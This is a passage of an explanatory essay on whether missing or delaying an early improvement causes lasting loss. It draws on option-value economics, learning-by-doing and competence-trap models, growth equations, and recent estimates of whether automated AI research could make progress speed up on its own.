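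| Setback | Cost with a 1,000-year plateau | Cost with a 10,000-year plateau |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 9 | 9 |
| Slow-down before the plateau | 45 | 45 |
| Permanent loss | 1,010 | 10,010 |
| Permanent diminution | 1,005.5 | 10,005.5 |

The loss from the delay is the same however long the plateau lasts, because people only exchange one year at level 10 for one at level 1. This is close to Christiano's point. When a commenter linked to Christiano's posts, Ord replied that the plateau argument differs from his own. The plateau argument shows that reducing the risk of extinction may matter much more than faster progress, but it doesn't show that faster progress could be harmful. For faster progress to be harmful, it would also have to bring humanity's end forward.

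Ord added that a delay can still lose a lot of value if the plateau is high. If humanity's descendants eventually live on billions of billions of worlds, one fewer year at that level is an enormous loss, though a small share of the whole. In the table, the one-year delay reduces the total by 0.09% with the shorter plateau and 0.009% with the longer one. Ord estimates that, over a million-year future, advancing progress by a year would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of surviving the near term. He thinks improving the chance of survival would be much easier.

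Another commenter questioned whether a lasting speed-up is possible. If progress runs into a plateau or a hard limit, the commenter argued, going faster only gets people there sooner, so the change is an advancement rather than a speed-up. Ord replied that it would still be a speed-up, but one that affects only the value people receive before they would have reached the plateau anyway. The slow-down in the table likewise makes the first stages take longer, and from the plateau onwards people are ten years behind. A third commenter doubted that anything people do now makes a noticeable difference after a few centuries, but the philosopher William MacAskill disagrees.

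Ord thinks a plateau is plausible but not certain, partly because humanity may not survive long enough to reach one. The comparison also assumes that the delay doesn't change the plateau's height. If a skipped step lowers the plateau by even 0.1%, the loss over 10,000 years is 100, about eleven times the loss from the one-year delay. A delay can lower the plateau even if nobody misses a prerequisite, because the universe is expanding and distant stars keep moving permanently out of reach. Ord calculates that each year's delay in setting out would lose about one in five billion of the stars humanity could otherwise reach.

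## The view that taking an early step can close off better ones

An early improvement can do more harm than good if it rules out a better one. People who worry about this point to a population of bacteria in which an early helpful mutation blocked a later one, to the QWERTY keyboard, and to irreversible changes in a civilisation's values. Economists have worked out the reasoning in most detail. Some study irreversible decisions, and others study how skill with an old technology can make a new one unattractive.

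### Waiting for information

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines when a planner should develop wild land whose future value is uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a similar question about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers conclude that planners who overlook what they could learn by waiting will make irreversible decisions too readily, even if they don't mind risk. Economists call the value of that learning quasi-option value.

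Suppose a town can build heating system A now. It would bring benefits worth 5 in the first period and 10 in the second, or 15 in all, but the town could never replace it. Engineers are still developing another system, B, which has a 30% chance of working. B will be worth 30 if it works and nothing otherwise, and everyone will know by the second period whether it does. If the town waits, it gets nothing in the first period but can still build A in the second and receive the 10.

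Waiting is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 on average, so the town should wait. A planner who ignores what the town would learn by waiting uses B's average value, 0.3 × 30 = 9. This is less than the 10 from building A late, so the planner values waiting at 10 and builds A at once. Fisher (1997) says in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have calculated this way.

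The planner's mistake always runs in the same direction. Choosing after the uncertainty is gone means receiving the better of the two systems in each case, and the average of the better one can't be lower than the better of the two averages:

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

In the example, the left side is 16 and the right side is 10. Fisher takes the difference, 6, as the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, instead compares the value of waiting, 16, with the value of the best decision the town could make if it had to commit now, 15, which gives 1. The planner undervalues waiting by 6, and the town loses 1 as a result.

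The town should wait whenever B's chance of working is above 25%, but the planner would wait only if it were above 50%. B's average value alone doesn't determine whether the town should wait. If B had a 10% chance of being worth 90, its average would still be 9, but waiting would be worth 18. If it had a 60% chance of being worth 15, its average would also be 9, but waiting would be worth only 13, and the town should build A.

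### What the case for waiting depends on

If the town could remove A at no cost, building it now would bring 5 in the first period and an average of 16 in the second, or 21 in all. Waiting would be a mistake, so the case for waiting depends on A being irreversible. In practice, irreversibility is often a matter of degree. According to the OECD chapter, a new forest may grow on cleared land and look much like the old one, but with different ecological features. If removing A cost c, building it now would be worth 21 − 0.3c, since the town would remove it only if B worked. Waiting is better only if c is above about 16.7, which is more than A's total benefits.

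The town also has to be able to build A later. Levinthal (2021), in *From Arms to Trees*, criticises a standard model of search for assuming that any option a firm turns down today will still be available tomorrow. Someone who passed up the chance to start an internet company in the 1990s could not expect the same chance ten years later. If waiting carried a probability d of losing A, waiting would be worth 16 − 7d, so building A now would be better if d were above one in seven.

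The argument for waiting depends on the town getting the information without building anything. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Hanemann calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. If the town could learn about B only by running A, it would learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would be worth 10. The town should then build A, even though it couldn't use what it learned.

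Waiting can itself do irreversible damage. Some people argue for postponing action on climate change until the science improves, to avoid wasting money on unnecessary controls. The OECD chapter points out that warming continues in the meantime, so a government has to weigh money it can't recover against warming it can't reverse.

Economists have seldom measured how much these considerations matter in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered much less than the choice of how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa suggested a far larger effect, though it had only 158 respondents. The cost to people of committing before they could learn more came to over 75% of what they would pay on average.

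Some evidence also comes from firms. Pindyck (1990) observes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most of their investments are hard to reverse and can be delayed. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with decisions by Canadian copper mines to add capacity. Those decisions were consistent with the price at which the theory implies the mines should invest. This is evidence that firms take the value of waiting into account, but it doesn't show how often an early investment prevents them from making a better one later.

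### How skill can keep a firm on an old technology

A firm can miss a better technology even when nothing prevents it from switching. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1994), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing*, modeled a firm that gets better at a technology by using it. In each period the firm chooses a setting z, such as the temperature of a furnace. The ideal setting y is slightly different each time, and the firm sees it only afterwards. Output is

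q = γⁿ[1 − (y − z)²]

where n is the technology's generation and γ, which is above 1, is how many times better each generation is than the last. The firm sets z to its best estimate of y, so its expected output is

γⁿ(1 − w − x)

Here w is the variance of the random part of the ideal setting, which no firm can predict. The variance x measures the firm's uncertainty about the technology. Each period of use reduces x to wx/(w + x), so the firm improves, but it can never expect more than γⁿ(1 − w) from one generation. To keep growing, it has to move to new generations.

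When a firm moves to the next generation, its uncertainty changes from x to αx + s, where αx is the old uncertainty that carries over and s is what is unfamiliar about the new generation. A firm loses more expertise in a bigger leap because each generation adds something unfamiliar. If α is 0.5 and s is 0.25, a firm that understands its present technology perfectly has an uncertainty of 0.25 after moving up one generation, 0.375 after two and 0.4375 after three.

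Suppose also that γ is 1.5 and w is 0.3, that firms can move up only one generation at a time, and that they choose whichever technology gives more output now. An expert firm, whose x is 0, expects an output of 0.70 from the old technology and 1.5 × (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.675 from the new one, so it keeps the old one. Since it has nothing more to learn, it makes the same choice in every later period.

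A beginner with an x of 0.2 expects only 0.50 from the old technology and 0.525 from the new one, so it switches. One period later, it is still unsure enough about its new technology to prefer the next one, and it keeps upgrading forever.

| Period | Expert's expected output | Beginner's expected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.88 |

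The beginner never masters any generation, but it overtakes the expert in the second period. The published version of the model, Jovanovic and Nyarko's *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (1996), also has a firm so skilled that it never switches again. In this model the firm falls behind because it is very good at something else, whereas Cohen and Levinthal worried about firms that fall behind because they know too little.

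### When overtaking happens

Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, divide the possibilities into four.

| | αγ above 1 | αγ below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s above (1 − w)(γ − 1)/γ | No firm upgrades | Only less skilled firms upgrade |
| s below (1 − w)(γ − 1)/γ | Only more skilled firms upgrade | Every firm upgrades |

The condition on s determines whether a perfect expert would lose output by upgrading. The condition on αγ determines whether the firm's uncertainty, x, lowers output more on the old technology or the next one. Raising x by 0.1 lowers output on the old technology by 0.1 and on the next by 0.1 × αγ. If αγ is below 1, uncertainty lowers output more on the old technology, so an unskilled firm has less reason to stay with it than a skilled one. Jovanovic and Nyarko expect α to be high for computer chips, because each generation builds on the one before.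 If α is high enough, skilled firms would upgrade and unskilled firms would not.

For the beginner to keep growing, constant upgrading must also leave it unsure enough to upgrade again. In the example, a firm whose x is above 0.1 prefers the next generation, and the beginner's x settles at about 0.16. With the other numbers unchanged, the expert stops while the beginner keeps upgrading only if s is between about 0.233 and 0.260. If s is lower, the expert upgrades too. If s is higher, the beginner eventually stops as well, although it may have passed the expert by then.

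A small one-time payment would also get the expert out of the trap permanently. The expert gives up only 0.025 of output by upgrading once, so a payment slightly larger than that would be enough. After one period with the new technology, its x would be about 0.14, which is enough for it to continue upgrading without help.

A firm that cares about the future would not need the payment. If the expert kept upgrading, it would produce 0.86 in the second period and 1.26 in the third, so it should upgrade now if it gives each period more than about 11% of the weight of the one before. Karp and Lee prove that wherever impatient firms could overtake one another in this way, some degree of patience prevents it. Patient firms upgrade at every skill level where impatient firms would, and usually at other levels too. They will accept a loss in the current period to do so.

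Firms can have good reasons to be impatient. Karp and Lee note that high interest rates make future output worth less, so overtaking is more likely where borrowing is expensive. And if everything a firm learns leaks to its rivals at once, it has no reason to bear the cost of learning, and will choose the technology that pays more now even if it cares a great deal about its future.

The assumption that firms must go through every generation in order matters as much as impatience. Jovanovic and Nyarko acknowledge that they don't explain why a firm can't skip one. If the expert firm in the example could skip a generation, its expected output would be 2.25 × (0.70 − 0.375), or about 0.73, which is more than its current 0.70, so it would leave the old technology immediately. Even longer leaps would raise its output without limit, which is unrealistic.

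To rule this out when α is below 1, s has to be above (1 − α)(1 − w), or 0.35 in the example. Karp and Lee say that this condition is consistent with overtaking, but the algebra shows that whenever it holds, any firm that prefers the next generation expects a loss on either technology. If s is 0.4 in the example, a firm prefers the next generation only if its x is above 1, and a firm that unsure expects a loss on both. So in this model, an impatient beginner can profitably overtake an expert only if neither is free to skip generations.

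### Competence traps

The expert in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model knows what it is giving up, but a firm can also become stuck because it misjudges the alternative. Levinthal describes a model he built with James March in 1981, in which organisations learn which methods to use while also learning to use them well. An organisation can become so practised at a poor method that a better one looks worse when tried. Management scholars call this a competence trap.

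Suppose a firm's usual method yields 10 per attempt. A new method yields 6 at the first attempt and 2 more at each further attempt, up to 14. The firm tries the new method once, gets 6, and drops it. If it had persisted for five attempts, it would have got 50 in total, the same as from the old method, and every later attempt would have yielded 4 more than the old method. A firm less practised at the old method, getting only 5 from it, would have continued with the new one after getting 6.

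Ordinary trial and error makes it likely that an early step will close off better ones. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe how organisations use a routine more after it has met a target and less after it has failed. The more an organisation uses a routine, the better it gets at it, and the worse a first attempt at anything else looks. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The myopia of learning*, add that organisations simplify and specialise to cope with confusing experience, which contributes to short-sighted learning.

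Denrell and Le Mens (2020) show that a firm can't fully escape this problem by experimenting more and thinking further ahead. They modeled a rational learner who looks ahead and optimally balances trying new options with using familiar ones. This learner still comes to prefer options that start well and get worse with practice over options of the same average value that start badly and improve. The learner tries an option less often if it disappoints at first, and so has less chance to correct a mistaken low opinion of it.

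*Great Vessels Take a Long Time to Mature* models an "early success trap", in which success can harm an organisation more if it comes early rather than later, because skill at exploring takes a long time to develop. All of this work is theoretical. It explains how early success could lead to worse results later, but it doesn't establish how many successful firms this happens to.

### Buying every generation or skipping some

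Even when a firm isn't locked in to its first purchase, buying early can change which later purchases are worth making. In Grenadier and Weiss's model, the older technology stays on sale after a new one arrives, perhaps at a lower price. Two firms facing the same choice may then act differently because of what they bought before.

A small example produces all four of their strategies. A machine costs 8 and yields 6 a year for two years. In the second year, a new model will arrive, also costing 8, and the price of the old one will drop to 3. The new model will yield either 15 or 8 that year. A firm that has used the old machine can get 1 more out of the new one.

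| | New model yields 15 | New model yields 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the old machine now | Upgrades (compulsive), gains 6 | Keeps it (buy-and-hold), gains 4 |
| Firm skips it | Buys the new model (leapfrog), gains 7 | Buys the old one cheaply (laggard), gains 3 |

Skipping is better if the new model has more than a 50% chance of being good. If experience with the old machine were worth nothing, a chance above one in three would be enough. If the experience were worth 2, skipping would never be better. Whether a firm should skip therefore depends a lot on how much it learns from one generation that it can use on the next.

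Now suppose the new model turns out to yield 12. A firm that skipped the old machine buys the new model, because it gains 4 that way and only 3 by buying the old one cheaply. A firm that already owns the old machine would get 13 for a cost of 8, leaving 5, so it does nothing and gets 6. Its first purchase has kept it from using the better machine. But both firms end up with a gain of 4, so the owner of the old machine is no poorer. A commitment that closes off a better technology is harmful only if the early gain was too small to make up for it.

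### Can waiting go on for ever?

A better option is nearly always on the way, so anyone who argues for waiting also needs to give a rule for when to stop waiting. A printer who turns down each new press because a better one is coming will never replace the old press, and will lose more than by buying too early.

Even a disciplined firm can put off a purchase indefinitely. Suppose a firm can buy only one press, which will last for ever. New presses are 10% better each year, and the firm discounts the future at 5% a year. Leaving aside the price, buying a year later always gives the firm a press worth about 1.05 times as much in today's terms (1.10/1.05). No purchase date is best, because waiting one more year is always better, so the firm never buys and gets nothing.

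The puzzle disappears if the firm has an end date or if improvement eventually slows to below 5% a year, because the firm should then buy at some point. A firm that will close in thirty years and doesn't discount the future should buy after 19 or 20 years, which gives it more than twice the total output of buying at the start. If the firm can replace its press whenever it likes, it has much less reason to wait. Endless waiting is therefore most tempting when a decision is irreversible, because the argument for waiting is most convincing then.

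Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a general stopping rule, which is to invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The town choosing a heating system would lose 5 by deferring, and the information is worth 6, so it should wait. In the second period it will know whether B works and have nothing more to learn, so it should build one system or the other.

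Levinthal discusses rules for choosing among options that appear one at a time. If each further look reduces the searcher's net payoff, the searcher should set a threshold and accept the first option that reaches it. Suppose the options are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and each look subtracts 2 from the payoff. The threshold is then 80, because another look has a 20% chance of beating 80, by 10 on average, so the expected gain equals the 2 subtracted. The search takes five looks on average. If each look subtracts 8, the threshold falls to 60.

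This rule requires the searcher to know what range of options to expect. Levinthal also describes the "secretary problem", in which a searcher sees a known number of options in random order, can only rank them against each other, and can't return to one after rejecting it. The best approach is to reject the first few to learn what the options are like, then take the next one that beats them all. With five options, rejecting the first two gives a 43% chance of getting the best, compared with 20% for taking the first. But if the best was among the first two, which happens 40% of the time, the searcher ends up with the fifth, however bad it is.

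The rule for the secretary problem assumes that options come in random order, so it would mislead a printer whose suppliers improve their presses every year. The last press is always the best, but a printer who waits for it goes without a new press until the end. The printer should compare the total output from buying at different dates, as in the thirty-year example.

Holding back can also make later opportunities harder to take. Limited staff and money are a reason to save resources for a better project, but Levinthal points out that an early success can bring in resources for later ones. If a firm invests 100 at 10% a year instead of holding it, after five years it has 161 to spend on the better project, provided it can get the money out in time.

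## Does a missed gain shrink, persist or grow?

The arithmetic of compounding supports only part of the argument people often base on it, that an early improvement is worth more than a late one. Invested money compounds because it earns returns on its earlier returns.

The best-known version comes from self-help writing. According to James Clear's *What is Continuous Improvement?*, a person who gets 1% better every day for a year ends up thirty-seven times better. In *Atomic Habits*, Clear (2018) compares this to compound interest and gives the calculation, 1.01^365 = 37.78.

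Missing one day removes one factor of 1.01, so the person ends the year 1.01^364, or about 37.4, times better than they began. That is about 1% lower than if they hadn't missed the day. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the result is the same whether they miss the first day or the last.

Missing the first day's improvement leaves the person 0.37 lower at the end of the year, and so does missing the last day's. The first day can seem more important because its improvement adds only 0.01 at the time, so the loss from missing it grows over the year.

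Timing does affect how long the person goes without the gain. The person's levels at the end of each day add up to about 3,715 over a perfect year. Missing the first day lowers this total by 37, and missing the last day lowers it by 0.4. A worker whose daily pay depends on skill therefore has more reason to avoid missing the first day than the last, but a runner preparing for a single race at the end of the year does not. Skipping every second day is much worse than missing one, since the person ends the year only about six times better than they started.

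The NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is a real sequence of this kind. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, equivalent to about 351 gains of 1%, or nearly a year of Clear's daily improvements. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% took roughly 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. If the improvements were independent, leaving out an average one would have reduced the final speed-up from 33 times to about 31.6 times.

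METR's figure of 16 hours is very uncertain, and because it is an average, it doesn't show whether each further 1% took more work than the last. Clear's calculation assumes that another 1% is always as easy to find, however good the person already is. Whether a missed gain shrinks, persists or grows depends on whether that assumption is true.

### Three cases of the growth equation

Economists often describe the speed of progress with an equation of this form:

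dA/dt = cA^φ

Here A is the level reached so far, t is time in years and c is a constant that scales the speed of progress. The returns exponent, φ (phi), determines how the level affects that speed. If φ is 0, the speed is the same at every level. If φ is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, as with compound interest. If φ is 2, doubling the level makes progress four times as fast. If φ is negative, progress slows as the level rises.

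Suppose c is 0.1, and Cora and Dan both start at level 1. Cora immediately takes a step that raises her to 1.1, and Dan skips it. The table lists Dan's level, then Cora's, then her lead in brackets as a percentage of his level.

| φ | Dan's delay | After 9 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 1.9 and 2.0 (5.3%) | 6.0 and 6.1 (1.7%) |
| 1 | 0.95 years | 2.46 and 2.71 (10%) | 148 and 163 (10%) |
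| 2 | 0.91 years | 10 and 110 (1,000%) | No finite level |

Dan is about a year behind Cora in every row, and slightly less where the gap between their levels becomes very large. When φ is 2, he is at 10 in year nine while Cora is at 110, but he reaches 110 eleven months later. The equation gives both of them an infinite level by year ten. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

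Cora's percentage lead is how much Dan will grow in the time he needs to reach her current level. If he is one year behind and growing at 2% a year, she is 2% ahead. If his growth speeds up to 50% a year, the same one-year delay puts her 50% ahead. The percentage gap shrinks when growth rates fall, stays the same when they are constant and widens when they rise.

### Why the delay stays fixed

The delay would stay fixed for many other equations too. Suppose the speed of progress is any function f(A) that depends only on the level and is always positive. Dan starts at 1 and eventually reaches 1.1. He is then exactly where Cora was at the start, so he progresses just as she did, and he arrives at every later level the same amount of time after her. That amount is the time he needs to get from 1 to 1.1:

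D = ∫₁^1.1 dA / f(A)

Nothing that happens above a level of 1.1 can change D. Progress could slow at a level of 5 and speed up again at 20, and Dan would still go through the same changes D years after Cora. Compounding on its own therefore never puts a later level out of reach, but it can make a short delay look disastrous to someone who compares their levels on a particular date.

This argument assumes that one number describes everything relevant about Cora and Dan. When Dan reaches 1.1 through other improvements, the equation doesn't distinguish him from someone who took the step he missed. But if a later step requires the missed one, Dan may be unable to take it even at 1.1. The equation can't represent this, so the value of φ isn't evidence about whether a particular step has a substitute.

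### How a delay can become a permanent loss

The speed of progress might be negative at some levels. Suppose Cora and Dan each run a workshop with fixed costs of 0.105 a year and equipment that earns 10% of its value a year. Cora's equipment is worth 1.1, so she earns 0.11 and has 0.005 left to invest. Dan's is worth 1, so he earns 0.1 and has to sell 0.005 worth of equipment to cover his costs. Her equipment grows and his shrinks, both a little faster each year. After thirty years, hers is worth 2.05 and his is worth 0.05.

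Growth is zero when the equipment is worth 1.05, and the skipped step left Dan below that threshold. A gift of only 0.06 at the start would have put him just above it, and he would have reached Cora's starting point after about sixteen years. This is a long delay for a small gap, but he would still have reached every later level.

A delay can also make someone miss an opportunity that expires. Suppose φ is again 1, and a customer will offer a contract to anyone who reaches a level of 2 before a deadline. Cora reaches it after 5.98 years and Dan after 6.93. Dan loses the contract because of the skipped step only if the deadline falls in the 0.95 years between the two dates, since both would miss an earlier deadline and both would meet a later one.

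If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in a twenty-year period that includes both dates, the chance of this is about 5%. Someone who faces twenty such opportunities over a long career, with independent deadlines, has about a 62% chance of losing at least one because of the delay. A fixed end date of the kind Ord describes is an extreme case, in which every remaining opportunity expires at once.

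Competition can have the same effect as a deadline. Suppose Cora and Dan sell in separate markets, and each has a rival whose product is at 1.05. Customers buy only the best product, and a firm without customers can't pay for research. Cora gets the customers and keeps improving because her product is at 1.1, while Dan, at 1, sells nothing and stops. Without his rival, the skipped step would have delayed him by less than a year.

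The result depends on customers all wanting the same thing and on nobody lending Dan money. A rival can also help if Dan can copy its methods. If copying closed a fifth of the remaining gap each year, a 10% gap would fall to about 1% in ten years.

### Ceilings and bottlenecks

Suppose progress slows as the level approaches a ceiling of 10, following the equation dA/dt = 0.1A(1 − A/10). Dan is then 1.06 years behind Cora. After fifty years he is at 9.43 and she is at 9.48, so her lead has fallen from 10% to 0.6%. He is still just over a year behind, but a year now makes little difference because neither of them is improving much. If the skipped step would have raised the ceiling, the gap would not disappear.

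Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe ceilings of this kind in AI research. Their paper is about whether AI systems that help with AI research could make progress speed up without any growth in other inputs. They give the example of the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If those programs are already 50% efficient, researchers can make them at most twice as efficient, however good their tools become. A team that misses an early improvement of this kind can end up no worse off than one that made it.

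Cunningham and colleagues also consider a system with two necessary parts whose compute requirements add together. Suppose each part needs 1 unit of compute, for a total of 2. One team finds an improvement that makes one part 10% more efficient, and another team misses it. The first team now needs only 1.91 units, which gives it a 4.8% lead. How this gap changes later depends on which part keeps improving.

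| | Lead when both parts cost 1 | Lead after one part becomes 100 times more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| The missed improvement was to the part that goes on improving | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| The missed improvement was to the other part | 4.8% | 9.9% |

In the first row, the improving part soon costs so little that a 10% difference in it is negligible. In the second, the neglected part grows to nearly all of the cost, so the missed improvement matters twice as much as it did at first. Someone deciding which early improvements they can skip should therefore ask which part of the system will limit it later, which may not be the part that limits it now.

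A missed improvement may also have no effect for years and then start to matter. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the amount of computing power used for training. If T is 1, labs with an A of 1 and 1.1 both have a capability of 1, because neither has enough computing power to benefit from a better algorithm. If both labs double their computing power, their capabilities become 2 and 2.2. A manager who compared their results before the expansion would have seen no benefit from the better algorithm.

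### When research effort grows

In the growth equation, c stays the same for ever. In practice, the number of people doing research and the money they can spend both change. If R is the amount of research effort, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = cRA^φ

Dan is now behind by a fixed amount of research rather than a fixed amount of time. Suppose φ is 0 and research effort, R, starts at 1 and grows by 5% a year. At the start, Dan needs a year to make up the step he missed. After fifty years, research effort is more than eleven times as large, so the same work takes about a month. Cora's lead has fallen to about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% when research effort was constant.

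The delay and the percentage gap both fade in this way whenever φ is below 1 and research effort keeps growing. If φ is 1, the delay still shortens, but growth speeds up enough to keep the percentage gap at 10%.

If research effort shrinks, the delay gets longer. Suppose φ is 0 and R falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. All future research then adds a total of 1 to the level. Cora approaches 2.1 and Dan approaches 2.0, so he never reaches the levels between 2.0 and 2.1. A missed step is most likely to be a permanent loss in a field that people are abandoning, even if progress there doesn't compound.

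### Estimates for the whole economy

This version of the equation also lets economists estimate φ. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of cR/A^(1−φ). If φ is 1, the growth rate is cR, so ten times as much research should make technology grow ten times as fast.

The historical record doesn't fit that prediction. Jones (1995) pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers doing research had risen exponentially while economic growth rates had shown no lasting rise. In a companion article, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones proposed a modified model that fits the record. Research still produces growth in this model, but the long-run growth rate depends only on outside factors such as the rate of population growth.

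In the equation, φ is below 1. Steady growth then requires ever more research. If research effort grows at a rate n, technology grows at n/(1 − φ). For example, if research effort grew by 4% a year and technology by 2%, φ would be −1.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their evidence from various other industries, products and firms also points to rising research effort and falling research productivity.

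If the eighteenfold rise in researchers took about 45 years and density doubled every two years throughout, φ is about 0.8. A firm that missed a 10% improvement in the early 1970s would have been about 100 days behind the industry. Once the industry had 18 times as many researchers, it could do that work in under six days.

This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, some of the extra effort was wasted and φ is closer to 1, so the percentage gap fades more slowly. The six-day figure also assumes that the firm shares in the industry's growing research effort. A firm that had to make up the work alone, with a constant staff, would not benefit from that growth.

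The value of φ matters more for a lasting cut in research than for one missed step. As Jones (1998) explains in *Growth*, a review of these models, a change in population size affects the long-run growth rate in some of them and only the level of income in others. Suppose a country permanently employs 10% fewer researchers than it could. If φ is 1, technology grows at 1.8% a year instead of 2%, and the country keeps falling further behind where it would have been. If φ is 0.5, the growth rate eventually recovers, and technology ends up 19% below the level it would have reached.

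### Estimates for AI research

AI research might differ from chip research because the AI systems it produces can help with the next round of research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI systems take over AI research, this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would keep improving AI software at a rising rate without needing more chips. In the growth equation, this would require φ to be above 1 once the feedback is included.

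Cunningham and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to measure this. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers need only half the computing power to train a model with the same abilities. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable models, and more capable models help researchers find further improvements. To find out whether progress speeds up on its own, they multiply three quantities:

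- *The return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1.
- *The effect of algorithms on capability* is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models.
- *The effect of capability on research* is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort.

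Progress speeds up on its own if the product of the three numbers is above 1. The first two multiply to 6.5, so the third has to be above about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, the engineers would have had to report a gain of more than ninefold.

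The estimate could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the true gain over the 16 points was twofold, the estimate would be about 4% per point.

The threshold of 15% is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold, by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI. If the newer estimate is right and their other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough for progress to speed up on its own. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year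 without a matching rise in progress, the threshold is higher than 15%.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose". They say shortages of data or computing power could stop an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for any such limit overwhelming. The paper also notes that the 9% figure has probably been rising, because better models have raised research productivity more than earlier ones did.

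These figures imply a value of φ if we also assume that twice the research effort produces twice the progress. A return to research of 1 then corresponds to a φ of 0 without help from AI. The feedback from AI adds 6.5 × 0.09, which brings φ to about 0.6. With Ho's estimate, φ would be slightly above 1. The next table shows what would happen to a missed 10% improvement for different values of φ, once the lab that missed it had become 100 times more efficient than at the start.

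| φ, including the feedback from AI | The other lab's lead by then |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.2 | 27.5% |

At a threefold improvement each year, a hundredfold gain takes a little over four years. The evidence doesn't yet rule out any of the last three rows, so we don't know whether the importance of a lab's missed improvement will have nearly vanished or nearly tripled by then. Even in the last row, the gap is far smaller than the thousand-per-cent lead Cora had when φ was 2.

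How soon the gap changes also depends on how quickly an improvement feeds back into research. A better AI model helps researchers only after its developers have trained, tested and deployed it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay, along with the strength of the feedback and the rate at which further improvements get harder. If each round of development increases a lab's percentage lead by 5%, so that a lead of 10% becomes 10.5%, the lead doubles after about fourteen rounds. That takes about seven years with six-month rounds and a little over a year with one-month rounds.

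### More chips and more money

The three-part calculation leaves out the extra chips that AI companies can buy as their products improve. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback and feedback between fields of research. In a simple simulation, if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes explosive within six years, much as it did for Cora and Dan when φ was 2.

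Forethought, a research organisation, has estimated the chance that each kind of feedback could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It put the chance at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates rest on qualitative analysis, so they are better read as informed opinions than as measurements of φ.

Limited computing power is the main reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simplest model treats thinking as the only input to research. If researchers also need to run large experiments, and better software doesn't make those experiments much cheaper, the model overstates the case for an explosion. In that case, the loss from a lab's missed improvements would shrink over time, as it does in other industries.

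If progress accelerated, a missed improvement would still cause only a short delay, but the delay would matter more. Forethought estimates that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a lab that misses a 10% improvement is about fifteen days behind. If growth rose to tenfold a month, a lab fifteen days behind would have only about a third of the leader's effective computing power. Cunningham and colleagues worry that small differences in skill could produce large differences in power this way. The lagging lab would reach the leader's present level fifteen days later, unless the leader had used those days to take the lagging lab's customers or cut off its chip supply.

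The gap would close again if both labs reached the same limit. Forethought estimates that after AI takes over AI research, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it stops improving. This very wide range comes from a simulation based on assumed values. Wherever the limit is, two labs that differ only by one missed improvement would reach it about fifteen days apart.

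## Is there another route? Evidence from evolution experiments

Evolution experiments can show whether a missed step has a substitute, which the growth equation can't. Researchers can withdraw the reward for an early step and count how many populations still reach a later one. They can also thaw frozen bacteria and let them evolve again from the same starting point.

### Removing the early steps

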